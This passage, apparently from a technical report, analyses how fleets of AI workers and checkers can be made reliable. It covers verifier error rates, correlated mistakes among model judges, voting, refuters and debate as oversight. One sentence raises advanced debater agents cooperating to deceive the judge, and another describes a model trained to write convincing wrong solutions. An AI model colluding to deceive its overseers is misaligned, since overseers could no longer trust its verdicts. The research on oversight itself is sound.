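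Choosing the top-scored answer sometimes does better than a yes-or-no check and sometimes does worse. Iyengar compared the two on answers from Llama 3.1 70B. On mathematics problems, the top-scored answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, against about 81% for answers that language-model judges had accepted. On graduate-level science questions, it was right about 43% of the time, against 46% to 49% for a single judge. Choosing the top score depends on how many of the very highest-scored answers are right, which can't be determined from the scorer's average accuracy.

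A fleet that improves a program through many small changes faces a similar problem if it keeps every change with a positive measured gain. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the example of a change that makes the program one point worse, measured with a typical error of one point. The fleet will keep such a change about 16% of the time, and when it does, the measured gain will average about half a point. Measuring a kept change again on fresh data gives an unbiased estimate of its effect, because the luck that got it selected doesn't carry over.

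### Checking several times

Suppose instead that three checkers read every answer to the hard problem, and the system accepts only the answers that all three accept. If the checkers make their mistakes independently, a wrong answer gets through with probability 0.02³, or eight in a million, and a right answer with probability 0.9³, or 73%. Precision rises from 31% with one checker to about 99.9%, but the system loses 27% of the right answers instead of 10%.

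With 100 workers, requiring three approvals instead of one reduces the chance that the system accepts at least one right answer only from about 60% to 52%, while the chance that it accepts any wrong answer falls from 86% to less than 0.1%. Requiring two approvals out of three would keep 97% of the right answers, but only 89% of the accepted answers would be right.

False rejections matter more when there are few attempts. Iyengar describes an agent that resolved 32.5% of a set of software problems with one attempt at each. When the system delivered only the attempts that a language-model checker approved, it resolved 25.1%, because the checker rejected some correct repairs and there were no other attempts to replace them.

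The 99.9% figure holds only if the checkers err independently. If all three always make the same mistakes, precision stays at 31%. Suppose instead that one wrong answer in 500 fools every checker, that the checkers otherwise err independently, and that each still accepts 2% of wrong answers overall. Three unanimous checks then give a precision of about 79%. Ten would give only 64%, because each extra check rejects more right answers while the wrong answers that fool every checker still pass.

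Further checks help only if they remove a larger proportion of the accepted wrong answers than of the accepted right ones. Iyengar derives the corresponding condition for majority votes. Real judges can fail to meet it, since a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight judges.

### Projects with many pieces

So far, each answer has stood alone. In a large software project or a long proof, the system merges many accepted pieces. If there are s pieces, a single error spoils the whole, and each piece has an independent chance e of still containing one after all the checks, then

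chance that the whole is right = (1 − e)^s

If a project has a thousand pieces and each has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that they are all right is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. For a 90% chance that the whole project is right, the error rate per piece must be about 0.01%, or one in 10,000. A project ten times as long would need one-tenth of that rate.

The rate e is the share of accepted pieces that are wrong, and it follows from the precision formula. If the checker with 2% false acceptances and 10% false rejections reviews workers that are right half the time, about 2.2% of the pieces it accepts will be wrong. That rate looks excellent for a single answer, but it makes a project of 32 pieces more likely than not to contain an error. If the workers are right 99% of the time, a project of 1,000 pieces has an 80% chance of being entirely right.

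The same calculation applies to an agent working through a long task alone. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents might fail at a constant rate for each minute that the task would take a person. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would then succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and one in sixteen four-hour tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that this kind of decline fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In some of the others, a strong model was almost perfect up to a certain task length and then failed.

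A constant-rate curve can fit the data even if the agent's failure rate changes during a task. Ord later concluded that the rate probably falls as a task goes on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates at different task lengths are not enough to tell whether it does. If some tasks are harder than others, the agent tends to fail early on the hard ones, so the tasks it hasn't yet failed are increasingly the easy ones. The overall failure rate can then drop even if the agent becomes more likely to fail as it works through each task.

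The chain formula underestimates the chance of a correct result if later work repairs earlier errors. In a formal mathematics project, a wrong definition may make a later theorem impossible to prove, which gives a worker a reason to correct it. If later work repaired 90% of the errors in the thousand-piece project, the chance of a correct result would rise from 37% to 90%. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-8B, recovered from only about 19% of its wrong steps. That repair rate would raise the chance from 37% to 44%.

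In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, evidence against the original error appeared before the run ended. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. The sample excludes successful runs, including any that succeeded because an agent corrected a mistake, so it doesn't give a general repair rate. The results do suggest that having the evidence available is not enough to ensure that agents correct an error.

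The formula overestimates reliability if later workers build on an error. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that, in software engineering, an agent's step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step, but 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. If a step's chance of being wrong depended only on whether the previous step was wrong, about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong in the long run. A team that had tested its workers only after correct steps would expect 3.0%.

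If the team put the 4.8% average error rate into the chain formula, it would underestimate the chance of a flawless run, because that average includes errors that happen only after an earlier step has gone wrong. If each step has a 3.0% error rate when all earlier steps are correct, the chance of a flawless 20-step run is about 54%. Using the average rate gives 37%.

Measuring e on short tasks may also underestimate a piece's error rate in a large project. When Zhao doubled the number of steps in a task, two models became less accurate even on the opening steps that the short and long versions shared.

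Errors may also be concentrated in a few difficult pieces, as *LEAD* (2026) found for long reasoning puzzles. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 pieces are certain to be right and the other ten each have a 10% chance of being wrong. The average error rate is still 0.1%, and the chance that the whole is right is 35%, close to the earlier 37%. But now the team needs extra checks on only those ten pieces. If the checks reduce their error rate to 1%, the chance that the whole is right rises to 90%.

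Splitting work into completely isolated steps can make errors permanent, because nobody sees enough of the project to notice them. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) shows that when a checker misjudges some steps, letting the system go back to earlier ones can limit the damage.

### The missing numbers

Using these formulas on a real fleet requires measuring how often its workers are right on problems of the relevant difficulty. Nobody knows this rate for an open problem, and it may be zero. If the checker accepts 2% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, 4% of accepted answers would be right at a success rate of 0.1%, and 70% at a success rate of 5%.

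The owner can estimate the share of answers that are right by subtracting the checker's false acceptance rate, a, from its overall acceptance rate and dividing by (1 − a − b), where b is its false rejection rate. If the checker accepts 288 of 10,000 answers, and a is 2% and b is 10%, then about 1% of all the answers are right, as are 31% of the accepted ones. These estimates are very sensitive to a. If a is actually 2.5%, the same 288 acceptances imply that only 14% of the accepted answers are right. If a is 2.88%, the owner should expect 288 acceptances even when every answer is wrong.

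The checker's two error rates therefore need to be measured carefully, and averaging them over easy and hard tasks can mislead. Using average error rates, Iyengar predicted that nine judge calls instead of one would give a gain of 10 percentage points on the science questions with 64 candidates. The real gain was 4.8 points. Predictions that used each task's own error rates came within 0.2 points.

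If a system uses several checks, someone also has to measure how often all of them accept the same wrong answer.

For a long project, the missing numbers are the error rate of the merged pieces, the share of those errors that later work repairs, and the number of later pieces that each remaining error spoils. Even the error rate is hard to measure when it has to be so low. A team could examine 1,000 merged pieces, find no errors, and still not know whether the rate was 0.1% or 0.01%.

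## Experiments on whether votes and judges err independently

On the hard problem in the last section, requiring three checkers to agree raised precision from 31% to 99.9%, assuming their mistakes were independent. Researchers have tested for independence in repeated answers from one model, in panels of different models and, in the 1980s, in human programmers. Errors were closest to independent in a puzzle with more than a million steps, where voting removed all of them.

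### A million steps without an error

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1). Language models that write out the whole solution usually succeed with up to five or six disks and almost always fail with more. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) instead gave each move to a separate agent.

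Each agent received the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returned the next move and the new position, which the system passed to the next agent. The system asked several agents to answer each step, and kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format before counting votes, because the model's reasoning had often gone wrong in them.

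Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to a single rival answer. If the votes are independent, the right answer wins a step with probability

1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k]

The chance that all s steps are right is this number raised to the power s. To complete the whole task with probability t, the system needs a lead of

k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p), rounded up to a whole number

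The team used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before it answers. It made an error on roughly one step in a thousand. At that rate, a system with one vote per step would almost certainly go wrong within the first 10,000 moves. Requiring a lead of two votes would give a 35% chance of a perfect run, and requiring a lead of three would give 99.9%. The required lead grows very slowly with task length. For a 95% chance of success, a million steps need a lead of three and a billion steps need a lead of four.

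Meyerson and colleagues set the lead at three, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly, using more than three million model calls. The expected cost is roughly csk / [v(2p − 1)], where c is the price of one answer and v is the share of answers that pass the format check. By this estimate, GPT-4.1 mini was thousands of dollars cheaper than the other proprietary models the team considered, including one that made fewer errors.

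A few steps were much harder than the rest, and one of them took 18 votes. In the wrong answers to that step, the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end, so it moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. Two of the competing answers contained this same wrong move but gave different positions for the disk afterwards, so the system counted their votes separately.

### What the puzzle made easy

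Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. Suppose each vote on some step has a 40% chance of going to the right answer and a 60% chance of going to a single wrong one. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the right answer has a 23% chance of winning. If it needs a lead of ten, the chance is less than 2%. In a task where every step has to be right, one step like this is enough to make the whole run fail.

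The puzzle avoided this because every agent's instructions contained a complete strategy, and the agent only had to apply a short rule to the current position. The team also knew beforehand how to divide the task and the correct answer to each step, so it could measure the error rate on a sample of steps before paying for the full run. Votes were easy to count because all correct answers to a step were identical.

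Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from finding one, and the million-step run tested only the first. In a smaller experiment, agents also chose how to split up multiplication problems, though multiplication has a known method and one correct answer. With enough votes, the system got every product of two five-digit numbers right and reached about 95% accuracy with six-digit numbers.

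A fleet on an open problem has neither. In the opening example, only one worker in a hundred finds the answer, so a vote among the workers could not pick it out even if the other 99 all gave different answers. The fleet must rely on votes among its checkers, which may recognise a right answer more easily than the workers can produce one. Those votes are much less useful if the checkers make the same mistakes.

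### How much is another vote worth?

The survey statistician Leslie Kish published a formula in 1965 that can put a number on this. If n judges have an average correlation r between their errors, then

effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

The correlation r is zero if one judge being wrong makes the others no more or less likely to be wrong, and one if they are always wrong on the same items. The formula gives the number of independent judges whose average would vary as much as the real panel's average. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

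| Average correlation | 3 judges | 9 judges | 100 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.01 | 2.9 | 8.3 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

The last row describes a real panel from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), in which nine models from seven companies judged 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, each model decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones.

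Each judge was wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. If these errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them, or 9%. With independent errors, about 0.02% of unanimous answers would have been wrong.

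Some of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a judge that disagrees with most people may still have a defensible reading. But the panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on the pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed. It was worth 2.0 votes on a task where the judges chose the better of two chatbot responses and each question had a fixed correct answer. The majority was right 92.7% of the time on that task, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators would have been worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the sentence tasks, so people also made shared errors, but fewer.

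The votes in the Hanoi experiment were much closer to independent. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues had the model answer the same 10,000 steps twice, and it got no step wrong both times. At one error per thousand steps, a correlation of 0.39 would have produced about four such steps.

### The same wrong answer

Two checkers that are both wrong about a question may still give different answers, and the disagreement can alert someone to the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. They used two public collections of answers, one from 71 models and the other from 349.

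In the smaller collection, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In the larger one, where most questions had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Some agreement is to be expected, because test-writers usually make some wrong options more tempting than others. The team also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with human ones. The models' errors were again strongly correlated.

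Models from the same company agreed on more wrong answers than models from different companies, but only by about seven percentage points in the larger collection and two in the smaller. The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even when different companies had made them. A team that replaces its checkers with more accurate ones should therefore expect fewer mistakes, but the new checkers may share more of the mistakes that remain.

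Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the others. The grader overrated weaker models because it marked a wrong answer right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated stronger models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. The second error is especially serious for a fleet working on a hard problem, because the only right answer may come from a worker that succeeded where the checker would have failed.

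There is less evidence about mathematical proofs. *Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction* describes three models that each attempted 15 competition problems and then checked one another's solutions. Eight of the 11 errors were sound attempts cut off by the limit on output length. In two others, models separately reached the same wrong answer through the same invalid step. With so few errors, the true share of errors of this second kind could be anywhere from 2% to 52%.

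### Are the models alike, or are the questions hard?

People who never speak to each other can also make the same mistakes. In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program and taking a vote among the versions' outputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea in 1986. Students at two American universities worked separately from one specification to write 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test inputs.

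Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different students had made equivalent mistakes on those parts.

Hard questions may also explain much of the correlation between language models. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, compared models' answers to 27,842 questions. The median agreement was 0.498, on a scale where zero is the agreement expected by chance. After adjustment for each question's difficulty, the median correlation was −0.018. In a separate test of ten models, a small dependence remained between models from different companies after the adjustment.

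Kohli came to nearly the opposite conclusion. On the first sentence task, difficulty accounted for only 7% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved. With a finer measure of difficulty, at least two thirds of the gap remained unexplained on every sentence task.

The two results are compatible because the studies measured difficulty differently. Kohli called a question hard if people disagreed about it. Zinner's method, which comes from educational testing, estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. A question that every model gets wrong and every person gets right would be easy by Kohli's measure and hard by Zinner's.

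When checkers miss an error in a proof, the remedy depends on why they missed it. If the checkers share a quirk, one from another company may catch the error. If the error is hard to find, another model of similar ability will probably miss it too, and the checkers need more time, better evidence or a proof assistant such as Lean. Fleets usually work on hard problems, so their owners should expect many errors that are hard to find.

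### Judging essays and research papers

A checker that works differently might make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this with two *decision models*, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model gives a probability for each answer on a fixed list and writes no reasoning. The researchers compared both with three ordinary language models on 5,003 judgements that people had also made about material such as chemistry answers, medical chatbot replies and learners' essays.

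The two kinds of judge often made the same errors. When Jev was most confident in a wrong verdict, the language models gave the same verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated the errors.

This limits the value of a second opinion. A common way to save money is to let the cheap judge decide the cases it is confident about and send the rest to a better one. This arrangement beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with the best possible cut-off, chosen using the correct answers. It did save money, since the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models.

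Some of the shared errors may not have been mistakes. On most of the tasks with graded marks, Jev and the language models gave lower marks than the human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch note that the raters may have followed unwritten conventions, in which case the judges were applying the written criteria more strictly.

Reviewing a research paper is closer to what a fleet's checkers do, because the reviewer must find weaknesses without a checklist. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei and colleagues (2026) had up to eight models from different companies review 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences, then compared the results with the original human reviews and decisions.

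A single model agreed with the human reviewers about as well as another human did, but adding models helped less than adding people would have. The eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans'. Even combined, the models missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses human reviewers raised.

Later stages of the review did not correct these errors. According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), ratings moved closer together after the models read one another's reviews, but no closer to the human ratings. The team also had nine models make the final decision on each paper. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of the papers when they worked from AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they worked from the human reviews. A final judge can therefore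 repeat a mistake from the reviews it reads, even if it would have decided correctly with better ones.

Conferences make mistakes too, so some of those contradictions may have been improvements. The main count of missed weaknesses also leaves out real problems that only the models noticed. The comparison is therefore better evidence about independence than about accuracy. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) also found that AI reviewers offered a narrower range of perspectives than human ones at a large machine-learning conference, where about 21% of 75,800 reviews were AI-generated.

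Models can also disagree often without being usefully independent. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) asked four models to review 200 published articles from leading journals. One model recommended rejection or major revision for 17.5% of them, and another did so for all 200. When Hamroun planted a serious flaw in each article, the models' detection rates ranged from 17.0% to 60.5%. A strict reviewer and a lenient one will often disagree, but the lenient one adds nothing if it catches only flaws that the strict one also catches.

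### One blind spot

For a fleet, the most dangerous errors are those that every checker accepts. Suppose again that a fleet produces 10,000 candidates for the hard problem, 100 of them right, and that each copy of a checker accepts 2% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones. This time, half of the false acceptances come from a blind spot that all the copies share, perhaps a false lemma the model learned during training. One wrong answer in a hundred depends on that lemma, and every copy accepts those answers. The copies err independently on all other answers.

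If the system requires three copies to approve an answer, about 73 of the 100 right answers pass. Almost no ordinary wrong answers pass, but all 99 wrong answers in the blind spot do. The precision is 73 / (73 + 99), or about 42%, instead of the 99.9% that independent checks would give.

More copies would only reject more right answers, so the precision falls from 45% with two unanimous checks to 26% with ten.

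The number of effective votes can hide this problem. In the last section's milder example, only one wrong answer in 500 fooled every checker. The correlation between two checkers' mistakes on the wrong answers is about 0.1, so three checkers count as 2.5 votes under the formula. About a fifth of the answers all three accept are wrong, even though 2.5 votes makes the panel look nearly independent.

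### Why agreement protocols do not help

In 1982, Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described how a group of machines can reach a joint decision when some of them are faulty. They compared the machines to generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. Their basic solution works if fewer than a third of the machines are faulty, even if the faulty ones send different messages to different machines. With 100 checkers, it could tolerate 33 that crash or send false or contradictory messages.

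Such a protocol guarantees that the healthy machines all reach the same decision, but not that the decision is correct. Suppose 70 of the 100 checkers approve a proof because they all accept the same false lemma. Each follows the protocol perfectly and reports its actual verdict, and the protocol ensures that every machine records the proof as accepted.

If a mistaken verdict counts as a fault, the group has 70 faulty members, more than twice as many as the protocol can handle. The limit of one third is reasonable for hardware that fails at random, since a third of the machines are unlikely to fail at once, but not for copies of one model, which may all be wrong about the same proof.

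A fleet can still use these protocols in its infrastructure, for example to stop two parts of the system from disagreeing about whether a result has merged. But the protocols require a correct majority to begin with, as the BOINC server did when it compared results from different computers.

### Other model families

Using checkers from several companies is the most obvious remedy and the most tested, but the results have been mostly disappointing. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven companies, the panel fell from 2.2 effective votes to 1.9. Part of the drop came from having fewer judges, but the remaining ones were also slightly more correlated, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. In the full panel, each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most alike.

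Zinner likewise found that models' failures did not cluster by developer. The choice of model can still matter, but a team cannot assume that models from five companies will err independently. It has to measure the errors its models share on the kind of work it gives them.

Simpler adjustments did no better. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the answers and increased the randomness in the models' output, and the panel was still worth about 2.2 independent votes. When the judges reasoned step by step before answering, it was worth 1.9. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, except for one method that closed about a fifth of it in one case but made the results worse on another task. Wei and colleagues tested six remedies on their reviewers, including more varied models, reminders of weaknesses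 they had missed and instructions not to conform. None of the six both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

### Other information

Checkers might also err more independently if they had different evidence. Zinner predicted that changing how evidence reached the models would reduce joint failures more than replacing one of them, but replacing a model worked better in both trials.

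A follow-up experiment gave a more encouraging result. In *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (2026), Zinner asked eight models to repair damaged records, either giving them all the same damaged version or drawing a version for each model separately from the same pool. With separate versions, the average failure rate was about the same (59.2%, versus 59.9% with a shared version), but all eight models failed on only 4.6% of the records, compared with 7.0% when they shared a version.

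That is a reduction of about a third in the failures that no vote could correct. The models' errors were still far from independent. If the models had failed independently at these rates, all eight would have failed together at most 1.7% of the time. The result also did not meet the study's preset standard for confirmation, so the effect needs another test.

Better evidence can help even when every checker gets the same evidence, because it makes the question easier. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), three models from different companies judged whether an AI review had found an error that the researchers had planted in a paper. The judges were given a description of the error, so they only had to look for it in the review. All three agreed in 93.5% of 4,084 cases, and rechecking the doubtful cases changed only 2.7% of all verdicts.

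A fleet has no such answer key for an open problem, but its checkers can often get part of one. In the earlier revenue example, three attempts all gave the wrong currency, and any checker that opened the source would have seen the euro sign. Checkers that see only a paper's text, like the referees in the 936-agent society described in a later section, cannot tell whether the experiment produced the reported numbers.

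### Running the code

When a candidate is a program, the checker can run it. The result doesn't depend on how the model reads the code, so running it ought to catch errors that every reader would miss. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent reviewed 300 small programs and was allowed to run them. It accepted none of the 157 programs with bugs, but it rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones, or 18%.

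The logs make the result less impressive. The agent used commands in 171 of the 300 reviews, and in 168 of those it ran only its own corrected version of the program. It ran the original program unchanged once. All 171 reviews ended in a rejection. The agent's false rejection rate was also close to the 17% of a chat model that came from the same company and could not run anything.

Letting a checker run code is therefore not enough. A safer design would have the surrounding system run the submitted program and give the checker the output, so that the checker cannot test something else by mistake. The experiment also used only one checker that could run code, so it could not measure whether several of them would share fewer errors. They might still share some, because if they all misunderstand what the program is supposed to do, they may all write tests that an incorrect program passes.

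## Experiments with checkers told to refute

Most of the judges in the last section gave a verdict or a score. A refuter has the narrower job of finding something wrong with the candidate. Researchers have organised this in four main ways, which differ in who has to prove what and what happens when the parties disagree.

### Four arrangements

Suppose a worker argues that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from zero upwards. The formula gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, so the claim passes a casual check. It fails at n = 40, where the result is 1,681, or 41 × 41.

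A *single critic* reads the argument and looks for a bad step. The critic bears the burden of proof, because the claim is accepted unless the critic finds one. If the worker disputes an objection, some systems keep the critic's verdict, while others have the two exchange messages until they agree or run out of rounds.

A *refuter with tools* can also run code or search for counterexamples. It could try each n in turn and find the failure in a fraction of a second. It still bears the burden of proof, but its counterexample leaves little to dispute, since anyone can multiply 41 by 41. If the search finds nothing, the claim may still be false for some larger n.

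In a *debate*, one agent must argue that the claim is true, another must argue that it is false, and a judge decides. The hope is that a judge who would never have thought of trying 40 will recognise the counterexample when a debater points to it.

On a *panel with a veto*, several critics work separately, and one surviving objection blocks acceptance, so the worker has to answer every objection. If nine critics approve the claim and the tenth finds the counterexample n = 40, the system rejects the claim. Some systems let the worker or another agent challenge an objection before it blocks acceptance.

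Real systems often mix these arrangements. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a search for defects in software and technical standards. In the first stage, one agent argued that a suspected defect was real and two others tried to show that it wasn't. The two opponents saw only the claim, so that the advocate's reasoning would not influence them. A suspected defect went forward if the advocate made a plausible case and neither opponent could refute it from the code. Later stages added more agents, a practical test and a critic from a different model family.

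### What the instruction changes

Telling a checker to refute answers should make it accept fewer wrong ones, but also raise more *false alarms*, which are objections to correct work. When one objection is enough to reject an answer, the false-alarm rate equals the false rejection rate.

The share of flaws that a refuter catches is therefore misleading on its own. Suppose a checker catches 60% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. When told to refute, it catches 70% of wrong answers and rejects 29% of right ones. Its owner could get the same result by keeping the old instruction and rejecting a random quarter of the answers the checker accepts. A fair test compares how many flaws two checkers catch at the same false-alarm rate.

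Without an instruction to refute, models are often too lenient. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge comments that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid comments but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge that approved everything would have been right more than 90% of the time.

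Newer models are better at checking mathematical proofs, but still not good enough for a hard problem. According to *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 accepted 78.9% of correct proofs and rejected 73.3% of flawed ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 94.0% of correct proofs and rejected 49.0% of flawed ones. If one proof in a hundred were correct, as in the earlier example, only about 3% of the proofs GPT-5.5 accepted would be correct.

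GPT-5.5 also rejected many flawed proofs for the wrong reason. It rejected only 55.1% of the flawed proofs with an explanation that matched the experts' account of the error. A wrong explanation matters little if the system discards the proof, but a worker that uses it to revise the proof will repair the wrong part.

### When any objection blocks acceptance

Suppose each refuter objects to half of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, and the refuters err independently. The system rejects an answer if any refuter objects.

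| Refuters | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 5 | 59% | 3% |
| 10 | 35% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 12% | under 0.001% |
| 50 | 0.5% | almost none |

With 100 refuters, about one right answer in 38,000 would pass. For 90% of right answers to pass, each refuter could raise a false alarm on only about one in 950. Real refuters raise some of the same false alarms, so fewer right answers would be lost than the table shows, but they also miss some of the same errors.

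Checking the objections makes the rule much more practical. Suppose another agent examines each objection and dismisses 90% of the mistaken objections, but also 10% of the valid ones. Ten refuters would then let through about 90% of right answers and 0.3% of wrong ones.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested a blocking rule on proofs for problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. In their most efficient version, a model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter. The system rejects the proof as soon as one check reports an error. On 300 proofs, this raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini caught from about 68% to 84%, but lowered the share of correct proofs that it accepted from 92% to 86%.

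This was better than randomly rejecting more of the accepted proofs, which would have caught only about 70% of the flawed ones at the same false-alarm rate. A majority vote over repeated checks hardly helped, because most checks miss a subtle error.

Some apparent false alarms were valid objections. Huang and colleagues checked by hand 20 proofs that GPT-5 had rejected but that were labelled correct in the benchmark. They found critical errors in nine and minor errors in another nine, and only two of the objections were nonsense. For Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. A strong refuter may therefore have a lower false-alarm rate than a benchmark suggests, while a weak one may simply be reporting faults that don't exist. The hand check covered only rejections of supposedly correct proofs, so it could only improve the models' scores.

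A team can also require several objections before it rejects anything. Jain and colleagues rejected a comment if at least four of the 14 judges objected, which caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and kept 95.5% of the valid ones. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid comments. The best number of objections to require depends on the judges and the task, so Jain's team needed human-labelled examples to choose it. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) instead varies the number of checks, and any single check can block a proof. It plots the extra errors caught at each setting against the extra false alarms.

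Asking a reviewer to look again can also add more false alarms than real findings. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, planted five errors in each of 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts, then had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. A single review found an average of 2.6 of the five errors and raised 5.2 false alarms. In another version, the reviewer then asked questions, received answers from a separate agent and reviewed the material again. The two rounds together found 3.0 errors and raised 8.5 false alarms. The second round added about nine false alarms for each new error it found.

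A program matched the reviewer's comments to the planted errors, so it would have counted a real fault that Song had not planted as a false alarm. All 30 items contained errors, so the experiment also couldn't measure how often the reviewer would object to a flawless one. Still, the decline is a reason not to keep asking a refuter for more objections until it produces some.

### Two debaters and a judge

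Debate was one of the earlier forms of adversarial checking that researchers tested on language models. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) cites two 2024 studies, by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, in which hearing from a stronger model could make a judge more accurate. Also in 2024, researchers at OpenAI tried a *prover-verifier game*, in which a small verifier learned to recognise correct solutions to mathematics problems while a larger model learned to write both correct solutions and convincing wrong ones. They wanted to train a model whose correct solutions were easier to check.

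Engels and colleagues asked how debate changes as models improve. They had models argue over questions with known answers and gave each model separate Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, as a debater and as a judge. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning debates. On yes-or-no reading questions, capability made little difference in either role.

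The team used the fitted curves to estimate how often weaker models could successfully oversee a model with a general rating 400 points higher. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent would expect to score about 9%. The estimate was 51.7% for debate and 10.0% for finding a deliberately hidden fault in a program. But a fleet's owner could not rely on a judge that succeeds about half the time. The estimates also come from curves fitted to short games, and they fall further for stronger models.

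Debate assumes that the debaters really oppose each other and that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. Engels and colleagues note that advanced agents might cooperate to deceive the judge, and that some positions may be easier to argue whether or not they are true. In a fleet, two copies of one model might also share a mistaken belief that affects the answer, and then neither would point it out.

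### Someone else's mistake

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether models treat a mistake differently when it appears to come from someone else. They inserted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and kept the cases where the model carried on without correcting it. Then they asked the model to audit its reasoning. In some versions, they also repeated the false statement, word for word, as a message from the user, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory.

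The model was much more likely to point out the error when the error appeared to come from outside its own reasoning. In ten of 12 combinations of model and subject, each with 30 tasks, the most effective label raised the share of errors flagged by 23 to 93 percentage points. Repeating the statement inside the model's own reasoning had little effect, so repetition did not explain the gain.

A general instruction to be suspicious also did little. Qwen2.5-72B flagged only 3% of the errors when warned that its previous thoughts might contain errors, compared with 17% when asked to audit its reasoning and 70% when the error appeared as a memory entry. It often worked out the right answer without saying which earlier step was wrong.

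That last habit limits what can be concluded from the experiment about reliability, because the labels did not significantly change how often the final answers were right. The gains were also in catching false statements, so they don't show whether the models would object more often to true statements from outside. Most of the models were older, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and some models trained to reason at length already flagged most errors in their own work.

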